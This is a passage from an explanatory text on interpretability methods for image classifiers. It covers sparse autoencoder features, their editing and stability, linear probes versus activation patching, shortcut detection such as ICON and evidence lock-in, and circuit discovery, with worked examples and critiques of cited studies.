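| Squared error | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Sparsity penalty | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Loss | 0.50 | 0.57 |

Without biases, the reconstruction is slightly closer, but the autoencoder's wheel feature activates even though there are no wheels. The sparse answer, with biases, has a lower loss but gives the ear feature a value of 1.4 instead of 2. Training can correct most of this error, but not all of it, by raising the encoder's weights for ears. With only the ear feature active at value $a$, the loss is $(2-a)^2 + 0.1a$, which is smallest at $a = 1.95$.

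Another version, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest values. Real autoencoders are much bigger than the toy one. Stevens and colleagues' autoencoder for CLIP, for example, rewrites each patch's 768 activations as 24,576 features.

The autoencoder's features come without labels, and some still have mixed meanings. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained an autoencoder on a ConvNeXt that classifies aircraft, then examined the 50 patches that activated each feature most. One feature responded mainly to rear landing gear but also to the area around the engines, and all its top patches came from Boeing 737s. An auditor who named it "landing gear" would expect it to respond to an Airbus's landing gear too, which the top patches don't support.

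### Changing a feature to test its name

Stevens and colleagues treat a feature's name as a hypothesis and test it by changing the feature. A user selects some patches of a photograph, such as the wing of a blue jay. The program adds up each feature's values over those patches, picks the features with the highest totals, and retrieves the ImageNet photographs that activate them most. For the wing, the retrieved photographs had blue feathers in common. If "blue feathers" is the right name, suppressing the feature should make the model classify the blue jay as a similar bird without blue feathers.

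Feeding the reconstruction back into the model would confuse the effect of the edit with the effect of the reconstruction error. The program therefore records the error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, before changing $f$ to $f'$, and adds it back afterwards:

$$x' = e + \hat{x}' = x + W_{\text{dec}}(f' - f)$$

The constant $b_{\text{dec}}$ cancels, and everything the autoencoder failed to capture stays in place, which can include part of the feature under test. In the toy example, lowering the ear feature from 1.4 to 0 leaves activations of (0.48, 0.36), which still represent ears at strength 0.6. If an edit doesn't change the model's output, the feature's name could be wrong, or the edit might not have removed enough of the feature.

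When Stevens and colleagues reduced the "blue feathers" feature, a classifier built on CLIP changed its answer from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage. In another test, a classifier built on DINOv2 labelled every patch of a beach scene. Suppressing a "sand" feature across the whole image changed the sand's labels to "earth, ground" and "water", and left the other labels nearly unchanged.

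Both results fit the features' names well, but they are selected examples, and there is no count of how often such edits succeed. The blue jay result would also fit a feature for "blue jay wing". Suppressing the feature in photographs of other blue birds and of blue cars would help distinguish the two interpretations.

Testing a feature on a wider range of images can show that its name is wrong, without any edit. CLIP had a feature that responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Stevens and colleagues looked for an equivalent in DINOv2 and found a feature that was active on the same Brazilian pictures. Its top ImageNet images were lamps, so anyone who had tested it only on pictures of Brazil would have given it the wrong name.

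### Where a feature fires and what causes it

A feature fires on a patch when it has a high value there. In a vision transformer, the evidence for the feature may be in other patches, because attention moves information between them. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) found a feature they named "despair" whose highest value was on a patch of floor in the background, although the evidence was a frowning face and some spilled pills.

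Causal feature explanation, a method from Han and colleagues, produces a heat map for a feature instead of a category. It traces the feature's value at one patch back through the autoencoder and the transformer, and scores every input patch by its contribution to that value. For one feature that fires on open mouths, the map differed from the location where the feature fired. Han and colleagues describe the feature as a "roaring face" detector that needs eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth.

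They checked the maps with patch insertion. Starting with a blank image, they added patches of the photograph in order of importance and recorded how quickly the feature's value recovered. Across the layers of a CLIP transformer, ranking patches by the traced maps restored the value much faster than ranking them by where the feature fired. Even features that fire on their own evidence showed a modest gain. Of the four tracing methods they compared, one designed for attention layers did best, ahead of integrated gradients, SHAP and the plain gradient.

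Patch insertion supports the ranking of patches, but not the claim that the roaring face needs two parts *together*, because a heat map divides an interaction into separate scores. An auditor could check that claim with the four-run test for interactions, using the feature's value in place of the logit. If the claim is right, the value should be high when the eyes and nose are both visible and low when either is hidden.

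Most features fire on or near their evidence. Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand and looked for ones that fired away from their evidence. Before layer 9 these were rare, and all belonged to the class token. Their share peaked at about 14 per cent in layer 22, and they were often abstract features such as "three" or "knight in armour". These figures are rough because, as Han and colleagues acknowledge, the judgement is subjective. Even so, an auditor who studies late layers, where features are closest to the model's answer, can expect to misplace the evidence for some of them.

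### Can people predict and describe features?

Colin and colleagues measured how well people understand features in six vision transformers. Two were trained on labelled images. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, are foundation models, which are trained on broad data as a basis for many tasks. The team trained a TopK autoencoder on each model, then took 559 ImageNet photographs and selected the three features that mattered most for classifying each one, which gave about 500 to 1,300 different features per model.

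For each feature, participants saw nine photographs that activated it strongly, heat maps of the regions responsible, and a synthetic image. One group then clicked where they expected the feature in a new photograph, while another described the feature in a sentence. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

The click score depends on where the clicked pixel ranks in the new photograph's heat map. If $p$ is the share of pixels with values no higher than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ is the same share for the map's average value, then

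$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the average ranks above 70 per cent of pixels and the click above 85 per cent, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.3 = 0.75. The table gives each model's median score as a percentage, along with scores for the same clicks using a second kind of heat map. Agreement measures how similarly people described the same feature.

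| Model | Click score | Click score, second heat map | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, labelled images, smaller | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.49 |
| ViT-B, labelled images | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.52 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.43 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.46 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.44 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.44 |

All four foundation models scored below both of the older supervised models on clicks and agreement. When the heat map is changed, they still score below ViT-B, which is the same size as they are, but DINOv3 and CLIP score above the smaller ViT-S. The photographs and the choice of features may also favour the supervised models, because the features were selected for their importance to ImageNet categories.

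A random click has an expected score of $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$, where $p_\mu$ is the share of pixels below the map's average, rather than the 0.5 that Colin and colleagues intend to represent chance. If the average ranks above 70 per cent of pixels, the expected score is 0.40. The baseline is lower for maps with a few bright spots, because their average ranks above most pixels. The study also found that features confined to small regions were easier to understand, and this finding is more credible because those features scored higher despite a lower baseline. Across the six models, the correlation between how concentrated the features were and the click score was 0.91. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored almost nine points above DINOv2.

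People's confidence was a poor guide. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, yet DINOv2 scored lowest on both clicks and agreement. An auditor who feels sure of a feature's name should still test it on new images.

The study also concludes that a model's performance on visual tasks is unrelated to how understandable its features are, but six models are too few to establish this. The correlations with classification and segmentation were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, so a real trade-off could have gone undetected even though none was statistically significant.

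### Images rebuilt from altered features

Two features can fire on the same parts of the same photographs and still mean different things. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) give the example of one feature that tracks whether a feather pattern is present and another that tracks how dense it is. To tell such features apart, they turn one up or down in the patches where it is active, then view the result with a decoder, a network trained to turn activations back into pictures. Turning up a feature whose most strongly activating images all had pale tail feathers made the tail whiter but did not change the bird's pose.

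To measure whether these pictures help, Gu and colleagues chose 1,000 features from each set of images and gave an AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, evidence about each one. The model then had to pick which of two similar photographs activated the feature more, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the model's accuracy, in per cent, for features of DINOv3.

| Evidence about the feature | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet |
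|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Top images | 66.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Top images and rebuilt images | 68.2 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Top images and low-activation images | 73.0 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

Rebuilt images raised accuracy by one or two points for birds and cars but lowered it on ImageNet, by 3.3 points when added to the top images alone and by 0.7 when added to both kinds of photograph. Photographs with low activation helped much more and need no extra network. Written descriptions did worse than top images in every column, though only slightly on ImageNet, which suggests that describing a feature in words loses some of what the images show. The judge was a language model, so the size of these gains may differ for people.

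The rebuilt images can also be unreliable. Editing a single patch feature moved it in the intended direction only 64.4 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for a random change. The figure was 87.0 per cent for class token features, which Gu and colleagues changed by editing many patch features together. An auditor should therefore measure the feature again after the edit before using the image to name it. Some of the visible change may also come from the decoder, which has to produce a plausible image from activations that did not come from a photograph.

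### What the autoencoder leaves out

A feature list covers only what the autoencoder can reconstruct. Researchers usually report reconstruction quality as $R^2$, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. In Colin and colleagues' study it ranged from 0.71 for ViT-S to 0.90 for SigLIP, so between 10 and 29 per cent of the variation lay outside the named features. If the effect of the food bowl is in that remainder, examining the feature list will not reveal it.

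Better reconstruction doesn't make the features easier to name. SigLIP had the highest $R^2$ of the six models and nearly the lowest click score. Sharma's autoencoder captured 99.8 per cent of the variation and still had a feature that mixed landing gear with engines.

### Whether separate autoencoders find the same features

Training an autoencoder begins with random weights. If "bowl" is a real part of the model's processing, a second autoencoder that starts from different random weights should find it too. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tested this by training autoencoders several times on the same activations. They paired each feature direction $d_i$ from one run with a direction from the other, choosing the pairing $\pi$ that made the average similarity as high as possible:

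$$\text{stability} = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\big(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

For a TopK autoencoder on DINOv2, stability, the average cosine similarity between matched concepts from different runs, was 0.54. Fel and colleagues interpret this, as a first approximation, to mean that a new run keeps half the concepts and replaces the other half. Half the pairs could be identical and half unrelated, but the average would be about the same if every pair had a cosine near 0.54, in which case no concept would have survived intact.

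Colin and colleagues counted features individually, treating a feature as recurring if any feature in the second run had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with it. By this looser standard, between 50 per cent (CLIP) and 84 per cent (DINOv2) of features recurred. Restricting their human test to recurring features changed no model's click score by more than about three points, so the features that failed to recur were not noticeably harder for people to understand.

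Fel and colleagues proposed the archetypal autoencoder as a remedy. It requires every feature direction to be a weighted average of real activations, or close to one, which keeps the directions out of regions without data. They reported a stability of 0.93 with almost no loss of reconstruction quality.

In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) trace this result to the directions each run starts from. Every run of the archetypal autoencoder began with the same set of directions, computed by clustering the activations, while runs of the ordinary autoencoder began with different random directions. On DINOv2 activations for pictures of rabbits, the distance between two runs (1 minus the stability above) was 0.43 for ordinary autoencoders with random starts and 0.24 for archetypal ones. When Brzozowski and Chung gave the ordinary autoencoders the shared starting directions, the distance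 fell to 0.07.

Agreement between runs that started in the same place is poor evidence that the features are real, because the runs did not find them independently. With different starting points, archetypal runs converged more slowly than ordinary ones, though Brzozowski and Chung tested this only on a language model. Their image experiment covers one category with one group of settings. Their criticism concerns only stability. Fel and colleagues also reported that archetypal features were better at picking out individual objects in artificial collages, with 94 per cent accuracy on DINOv2 compared with 81 per cent for TopK, and Brzozowski and Chung did not test that result.

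Cosine similarity can also make unrelated features look alike. If all the activations share a large average component, every direction built from them points roughly the same way. The average cosine between pairs of DINOv2 cluster centres was 0.30, and it fell to about zero after Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean activation.

The instability of features matters most for claims that a model lacks one. Stevens and colleagues searched DINOv2's features for ones specific to a country, found none comparable to CLIP's, and attributed the difference to CLIP's training on captions. That may be right, but a feature missing from one autoencoder could appear in another trained on the same activations. For the same reason, an auditor who finds no "food bowl" feature in one autoencoder trained on a cat classifier's activations can't be sure the classifier lacks one.

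## Information a model holds and information it uses

An auditor who already suspects that the classifier relies on the food bowl can look for it in the activations without an autoencoder. They label photographs as having a bowl or not, run them through the classifier, and train a second, much simpler classifier to tell the two sets apart using the activations of one layer. If it succeeds, the layer holds information correlated with the presence of a bowl, but the "cat" logit may not depend on that information.

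### Reading a concept from activations

The simple classifier is usually a linear probe. From the activations $h$ it computes the probability of a bowl as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, while the network's own weights stay fixed. A concept is decodable from a layer if the probe does clearly better than guessing on new photographs.

A probe can detect information in activations that the rest of the network doesn't use. Suppose the last layer has one activation for ears and one for bowls, and the cat logit is 3 times the ear activation plus 0 times the bowl activation. A probe on this layer can detect bowls perfectly, but removing the bowl leaves the cat logit unchanged.

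A probe for bowls can succeed on a layer that holds no separate information about bowls. Suppose 500 of 1,000 photographs show cats, and bowls appear in 450 of these and in 50 of the others. If the layer holds a single activation that is 1 for cats and 0 otherwise, a probe that answers "bowl" whenever the activation is 1 will be right 900 times. This 90 per cent accuracy comes from how often cats and bowls appear together in the chosen photographs. If half the cat photographs and half the others had bowls, the probe would do no better than guessing.

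An auditor can use the same labels to compute a concept activation vector $v$, which *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) describes as pointing from examples without the concept to examples with it. The auditor can then compute $\nabla z \cdot v$, the rate at which the cat logit $z$ changes as the activations move along $v$. TCAV, which did badly on the planted coloured blocks, measures this kind of sensitivity. Unlike a probe's accuracy, this sensitivity depends on the model's output.

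The result depends on how the auditor finds the direction. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, point out that a probe's direction may detect a concept well but differ from the direction along which activations change with the concept. Suppose a bowl adds 1 to the first of two activations, and bright lighting adds the same amount to both. The best probe subtracts the second activation from the first to cancel the lighting, so its direction is (1, −1). If the cat logit is the sum of the two activations, moving along (1, −1) doesn't change it, and the test shows no sensitivity, even though adding a bowl raises the logit by 1. Subtracting the average activations without bowls from the average with them gives (1, 0), provided the lighting is the same on average in both groups, and moving along this direction does change the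 logit.

Brain researchers have the same problem when they decode what a person saw or did from a scan. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) gives a counterexample that also applies to classifiers. If a bowl feature activates a kitchen feature, and only the kitchen feature directly raises the cat logit, a decoder that has both features can predict the logit from the kitchen feature and ignore the bowl feature, even though the bowl feature is also a cause.

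### Replacing activations from another image

Activation patching tests whether the output depends on particular activations by replacing them:

1. Run the model on a source image and save its activations at every layer.
2. Run it on a target image that differs in a known way, such as a missing object.
3. At one layer, replace the target's activations at chosen positions with the saved ones.
4. Let the remaining layers compute the output from this mixture.
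5. Compare the result with the target's original output, then repeat with other positions and layers.

If the output moves towards the source's output, the replaced activations influenced it. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) used both this procedure and linear probes on a vision transformer they trained to count between one and ten black squares and rectangles. Every object filled whole patches, so they could replace exactly the activations at one object's position.

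In the main example, the source image had a square and a rectangle, and the target had only the square. Copying the activations at the rectangle's position changed the answer from 1 to 2, but only in early layers. In the middle layers, copying the activations at the square's position also changed the answer to 2, although the square was in both images. By then, those activations must have carried information about the rest of the source image.

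The probes had to read the total count from single positions. Their accuracy did not match the effects of patching:

| Activations | Can a linear probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Object positions, middle layers | Only weakly | Yes |
| Object positions, last layers | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| Class token, middle layers | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
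| Class token, last layers | Yes | Yes |

In the last layers, a probe can therefore read the count from the object positions, but the model does not use it there. In the middle layers, these positions affect the answer before a probe can read the count from them accurately. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still adding information to the class token in the middle layers, so a replacement made there does not last. After the last attention layer, the architecture prevents object positions from affecting the answer, because the classification head reads only the class token.

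The evidence that the model uses the count before probes can decode it is weaker than the evidence that a decodable count can go unused. The probes had to distinguish ten counts after training on about 750 images, with activations of 768 values each, whereas changing an answer from 1 to 2 may take only a rough signal for "more than one". Patching also did not fully restore higher counts. When the source had three objects and the target had only the rectangle, copying the rectangle's activations raised the answer to 2 but never to 3. Huang and Chang checked 20 image pairs on a single trained model.

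Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text, has a similar mismatch. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) identified the direction in one layer that had the strongest effect when altered. That direction distinguished two kinds of task with only 54 per cent accuracy, while randomly chosen directions averaged 82.5 per cent.

### Testing correlated concepts together

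Patching needs pairs of images that differ only in the concept, and such pairs can't be obtained for the age or sex of a person in a brain image. For such cases, *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) proposes analysing all the suspected concepts at once. ICON estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations is associated with each concept, after accounting for the other concepts and the outcome the model predicts.

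The method first finds a pair of combinations, one of activations and one of concepts, that vary together as strongly as possible. It then removes what this pair explains and finds the next pair. Within each pair, it ranks the concepts by weight and assigns each one only the variation that higher-ranked concepts have not already explained. The shares for the concepts, the outcome and the unexplained remainder add up to 1.

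Suppose bowls explain 40 per cent of the variation in a layer's activations. Tiled floors correlate with bowls at 0.6 and have no other link to the activations. On their own, tiles would appear to explain 0.6² × 40, or about 14 per cent. ICON accounts for the bowls first, after which the tiles explain nothing more.

Rane and colleagues tested this on classifiers of skin photographs. They trained ten models, adding a microscope-lens artefact to a different share of the melanoma images for each, from 0 to 90 per cent. Across the ten models, the artefact's share of the total importance ICON gave to the listed concepts and outcomes at the output rose from about 0 to 43 per cent. They then audited the model trained without the artefact, using test sets in which the artefact was increasingly common among melanomas. In the last two layers, ICON's score for the artefact stayed below 1 per cent, while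 the probe's rose as high as 12 per cent. The model's early layers encoded the artefact, but later layers filtered it out.

They also audited a model for identifying binge drinkers from brain scans, which had an accuracy of 60.0 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. ICON identified sex as the main premise. When they retrained the model on a subsample in which sex no longer predicted drinking, accuracy fell to 53.3 per cent. Some of this drop could come from having fewer training scans. Retraining on an equally small sample that kept the correlation would show how much.

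In a second model, which predicts age from brain scans, employment status was the probe's highest-scoring concept apart from age. ICON attributed 77 per cent of the variation in the prediction to age and almost none to employment, and a separate statistical test found no significant link between employment and the prediction after accounting for age and other concepts. The probe may have scored employment highly because it is easy to guess from age.

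ICON avoids false alarms by assigning shared variation to the strongest candidate, so it could miss a real premise. If a model uses both bowls and tiles, and the two nearly always appear together, ICON will credit most of the tiles' contribution to the bowls. It could likewise credit a shortcut's contribution to the correct label if the two are closely correlated. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that ICON detects only linear relationships, and only for concepts the auditor supplies. The unexplained share, about 22 per cent for the age prediction, may come from missing concepts or non-linear encoding. Because the method measures only correlations, they recommend confirming its findings with targeted tests.

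*Representation Is Not Reliance* (2026), by Gröbner, Arnold and Clement, presents diagnostics that automatically discover candidate shortcut concepts in a model trained on biased data, without starting from a list, and then follow the matching image regions through the layers. These concepts predicted the label in the biased data but not after the bias changed. The same concepts were still distinct in a model trained without the bias, and they predicted the label again when the test data had the original bias. Finding a shortcut concept in a model's activations, even one that predicts the label, therefore doesn't show that the model learned the shortcut. To test for that, the researchers weakened the concepts in the shortcut model and found that its reliance on the shortcut changed.

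### Following a cue from layer to layer

A model may depend on information at one layer and position, but not at the same position a few layers later. Wang and Lu developed Inference Dynamics to trace this change for a single cue. They compared each original image from Waterbirds or UrbanCars with an edited version in which only the background or the second object had changed. In the main tests, new backgrounds were of the opposite type, such as land instead of water. They kept only pairs in which the edit lowered the logit of the originally predicted category by at least 0.5.

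The model processes both images, and two scores compare the runs at every layer. Evidence locality measures where the activations differ. If $\delta_l(u)$ is the difference between the two runs at position $u$ of layer $l$, the score is

$$L_l = \frac{\sum_{u\,\in\,\text{cue}} \lVert \delta_l(u)\rVert}{\sum_{\text{all }u} \lVert \delta_l(u)\rVert}$$

If the differences have a total size of 10 and those at the background's own positions account for 9, locality is 0.9. Locality falls as the background's influence spreads to positions over the bird or to the class token.

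Withdrawability measures whether an intervention at the cue's original positions can still undo its effect. Wang and Lu take the run on the original image, replace the activations at the cue's positions with those from the cue-free run, and let the remaining layers finish. Then

$$W_l = \frac{\text{original logit} - \text{patched logit}}{\text{original logit} - \text{cue-free logit}}$$

Suppose the "waterbird" logit is 8 for a duck on a lake and 3 for the same duck on land. If patching an early layer lowers the logit to 4, $W$ is (8 − 4)/(8 − 3) = 0.8, so the patch reproduces 80 per cent of the effect of changing the photograph. If patching a late layer lowers it only to 7.5, $W$ is (8 − 7.5)/(8 − 3) = 0.1. Wang and Lu use the term "evidence lock-in" for cases where $W$ stays at or below 0.2 for three consecutive layers.

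The table gives their results. The last column is the median depth at which lock-in began, where 0 is the first layer tested and 1 is the last.

| Images and model | Locality fell first | Stable lock-in | Onset of lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 0.61 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 88.5% | 93.1% | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 86.2% | 0.66 |
| UrbanCars, ViT-B/16 | 82.9% | 89.4% | 0.62 |

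In every patched run, the lake is still in the photograph, and the model has already processed it in all the earlier layers. Patching removes the cue from only one set of positions at one layer. When the lake is missing from the photograph itself, the logit is 3, because an ordinary classifier retains nothing from other images. The paper's subtitle, "Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed", could wrongly suggest that a classifier still responds to a lake that is no longer in the photograph. Wang and Lu use "lock-in" to mean only that the cue's influence can no longer be removed at the place where it entered.

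The word "removed" is also imprecise for backgrounds, because the duck's new background is land, which may count against "waterbird". If it does, the fall from 8 to 3 combines the loss of the lake with the effect of the land. Wang and Lu also tried backgrounds chosen without regard to type, to check whether the depth of lock-in depended on the swap.

### How much of lock-in follows from the design

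Some loss of withdrawability is inevitable in a vision transformer, because attention mixes information across positions and the logits are computed from the class token alone. Wang and Lu never replace the class token, since it has no position in the image. After the last block, replacing every background patch can't change the logit, so $W$ is exactly 0 there whatever the model has learned. If they replaced the class token along with all the patches, the rest of the run would be identical to the cue-free run, and $W$ would be 1 at every layer.

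Lock-in is less inevitable in a ResNet, which averages its final maps over all positions before computing the logits. At the last layer, $W$ is therefore the share of the logit change that comes from background positions. If $W$ is still below 0.2 there, over four-fifths of the background's effect comes from positions over the bird. The filters can move background information to those positions, but the architecture doesn't require them to move so much.

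In Wang and Lu's controls, patching unrelated regions did not reproduce the pattern of early control followed by lasting loss, so the pattern is specific to the cue's positions. Widening the patched region around the cue delayed lock-in but did not prevent it. These controls do not show how much of the effect in the transformer had moved to the class token. Patching the class token along with the background would show this.

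The finding that locality falls first depends partly on the thresholds. Wang and Lu count locality as having fallen once it drops to half its initial value for two layers, but $W$ has to drop to 0.2 for three layers. If both scores started at 1 and fell by 0.1 per layer, locality would reach its threshold after five layers and $W$ after eight, even though the curves were identical. Using the same threshold for both would make the order more informative.

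Measuring the bird the same way as the background would also help. If the bird, which is legitimate evidence, locks in at the same depth, then lock-in is a general property of how these networks combine information, not a sign of a problem with shortcuts. A BagNet would also be a useful comparison, because its small windows limit how far a cue can spread.

### Repairing a prediction before lock-in

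Wang and Lu used their measurements to build a repair method, Evidence Reset, which adds two small networks to the classifier without changing its weights. The first takes the image and a mask of the suspected cue as input and selects a layer, ideally one where the cue has begun to spread but $W$ is still high. The second erases the activations at the cue's positions in that layer and fills them in from their surroundings, as if the cue were absent. Training requires the paired images, but the finished method needs only a single image and its mask.

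The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over the two architectures.

| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Group DRO | 91.0% | 68.9% |
| Removing the cue from the input | 85.7% | 63.8% |
| Reset at one fixed layer | 91.4% | 73.9% |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 77.3% |

Evidence Reset lowered average accuracy by only 0.5 points on Waterbirds and 0.1 on UrbanCars compared with ordinary training. Resetting at one well-chosen layer achieved most of its gain, and selecting the layer for each image added 2.4 points on Waterbirds and 3.4 on UrbanCars.

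The method is limited because it needs a mask. For Waterbirds, the mask came from bird outlines supplied with the dataset, so it marked exactly which pixels were bird and which were background. In the field, a person or another program would have to outline the bird in every photograph, and someone would already have to suspect that the background was influencing the model. Group DRO doesn't need a mask at test time, although it needs group labels for training.

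Wang and Lu also report that the best layer for a repair came before lock-in in 83 to 91 per cent of cases, which they treat as independent support for the concept. But the repair changes the same positions as the patching test, so where the exact cue-free activations no longer change the answer, reconstructed ones are unlikely to change it either.

### Training a model not to use what it encodes

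Developers can also try to stop a model from using a concept without removing it from the activations. Fel, Kowal and colleagues call this reliance shaping. They estimate the concept's direction $v$ and add a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla s(h)\cdot v)^2\big]$$

Here $s(h)$ is the score the model computes from the activations $h$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a cat score is 3 times an ear activation plus 2 times a bowl activation, its sensitivity along the bowl direction is 2 and the penalty is $4\lambda$. Training can reduce the penalty to zero by changing the bowl weight from 2 to 0, but the bowl activation remains.

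Fel and colleagues tested several versions of the penalty on a harder variant of Waterbirds, in which every training bird appeared on the matching background, so the bird and the background predicted the label equally well. The team therefore used 64 birds, each shown on both land and water, to estimate the background direction from the difference in average activations between the two settings. A DINOv2 model with ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 51.6 per cent. With the penalties on its last layer, it reached between 93 and 97.7 per cent.

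These accuracies show that the models had become much less dependent on the background. Whether the background could still be decoded depended on the form of the penalty. With the version above, it could be read almost perfectly along the original direction. With others, including the most accurate, neither that direction nor a newly trained non-linear probe could recover the background, which suggests that the last layer no longer encoded it.

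When the team kept the penalised direction fixed during training, the model began to encode the background along a different direction, where the penalty had no effect. They therefore re-estimated the direction every 100 training steps. An auditor who kept using the original probe on such a model could wrongly conclude that the information had disappeared.

A model can also hold information that no linear probe detects well. Suppose two activations are always 1 or −1, with equal signs for water and opposite signs for land. If each combination is equally common within its type, both activations average zero for water and for land, so the difference between the averages gives no direction. But the product of the activations is always 1 for water and −1 for land. Fel and colleagues found a similar kind of encoding when they applied LEACE, a concept-erasure method, to a middle layer of DINOv2.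 The accuracy of linear probes there fell close to chance, while a non-linear probe still separated the backgrounds almost perfectly. Within two layers, linear probes could detect the background again.

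## Circuits that connect features to a category

An auditor may know that a classifier has a bowl feature and that the cat logit depends on it without knowing which steps connect the two. A proposed circuit is a claim about what those steps are.

### Windows above, wheels below

*Zoom In* (Olah et al., 2020) describes a unit in InceptionV1, a CNN also known as GoogLeNet, that responds to cars. Three units in the previous layer appear to detect windows, car bodies and wheels. Each convolutional weight applies to a position in the car unit's filter, so the weights show where each car part raises or lowers the unit's activation. Windows raise it at the top of the filter and lower it at the bottom. Wheels do the opposite, and car bodies raise it mostly at the bottom.

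Suppose a unit adds 2 for windows in the upper part of its input and subtracts 1 for windows in the lower part, and does the reverse for wheels. An upright car then scores 2 + 2 = 4. An upside-down car scores −1 − 1 = −2, which the network sets to zero. The unit would therefore respond to the arrangement of the parts as well as their presence, and turning photographs of cars upside down would test this.

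The weights come from the network itself, so there is little doubt that the wheel unit excites the car unit. The units' names are less certain, because they are based on synthetic images and on photographs that activate the units strongly. The account does not include an experiment that removes the three inputs and measures how much of the car unit's activation remains, or one that traces the car unit's effect on the logit of a category such as "sports car". Tracing that effect would be hard, since Olah and colleagues found that the next layer spreads the car feature over units that mainly respond to other things, such as dogs.

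### Circuits of units and circuits of connections

A circuit can be a list of units or a list of connections. If one wheel unit feeds both "car" and "bicycle", removing the unit weakens both categories. Cutting only its connection to the car unit leaves the evidence for bicycles in place, so a list of connections can be more specific.

Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, search a model for circuits of units that respond to a single photograph. They start from every unit whose activation ranks in the top 1 per cent across all images. They set each of these units to zero and record which units in the next layer lose the most activation. They keep a link between two units if the pair also share more of their top images than average, then repeat the process from the newly added units until no more links qualify. Each starting unit gives its own circuit. A photograph of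 a scoreboard had 17, including circuits for the sky, the flags and the clock.

To test the circuits, Kwon and colleagues removed all the units in them and measured the logit on 100 ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50's average logit fell from 17.2 to 6.4. Removing the same number of units at random lowered it only to 15.7, and removing units outside the circuits lowered it to 16.1. The chosen units matter, but the search begins with the most active ones, so some of the difference may come from their activity rather than their connections. A better control would remove equally active units that the search had left out.

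They also used the circuits to examine why ResNet-50 had misclassified a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. When they set the units of a circuit related to soccer balls to zero, the schipperke logit rose, so that circuit is a plausible source of the mistake in this one photograph.

### Cutting connections one at a time

In a vision transformer, each attention head and each MLP (a small network that processes every patch separately) adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The input to a later component is therefore a sum with one term for each earlier component. An experimenter can change one term in one component's input and leave the rest alone. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) treat each term as a connection. To keep the number manageable, they give all the heads in a layer a single shared input. A model with 12 layers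 of 12 heads then has about 2,000 connections.

Their method, Vi-CD, finds a circuit for one category as follows:

1. Collect 128 photographs that the model classifies correctly. In a copy of each, a program cuts out the object and fills the gap with plausible background, which is called inpainting.
2. Run the model on both versions and save what every component adds to the residual stream.
3. Start with the original photograph's values on every connection. Replace the value on one connection with the value from the inpainted copy and measure how far the category's logit moves. If it barely moves, prune the connection by leaving the replacement in place. Otherwise, restore the original value. Repeat for the other connections.
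4. Measure accuracy when only the remaining connections, the circuit, carry values from the original photograph.

If $r_u(x)$ is what component $u$ contributes for the original photograph $x$, and $\tilde{x}$ is the inpainted copy, the input to component $v$ is

$$\text{in}_v = \sum_u \big(i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x})\big)$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the connection from $u$ to $v$ belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise. This is activation patching applied to single connections.

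Żukowska and colleagues call a circuit faithful if

$$M(\text{all connections}) - M(\text{circuit}) \le \epsilon$$

where $M$ measures performance on the task and $\epsilon$ is the loss they are willing to accept. $M$ should differ from the measure that guided the pruning, so they prune by logit and test by accuracy. If the whole model classifies all 128 photographs correctly and the circuit classifies 110, the difference is 0.14, and the circuit is faithful for an $\epsilon$ of 0.2.

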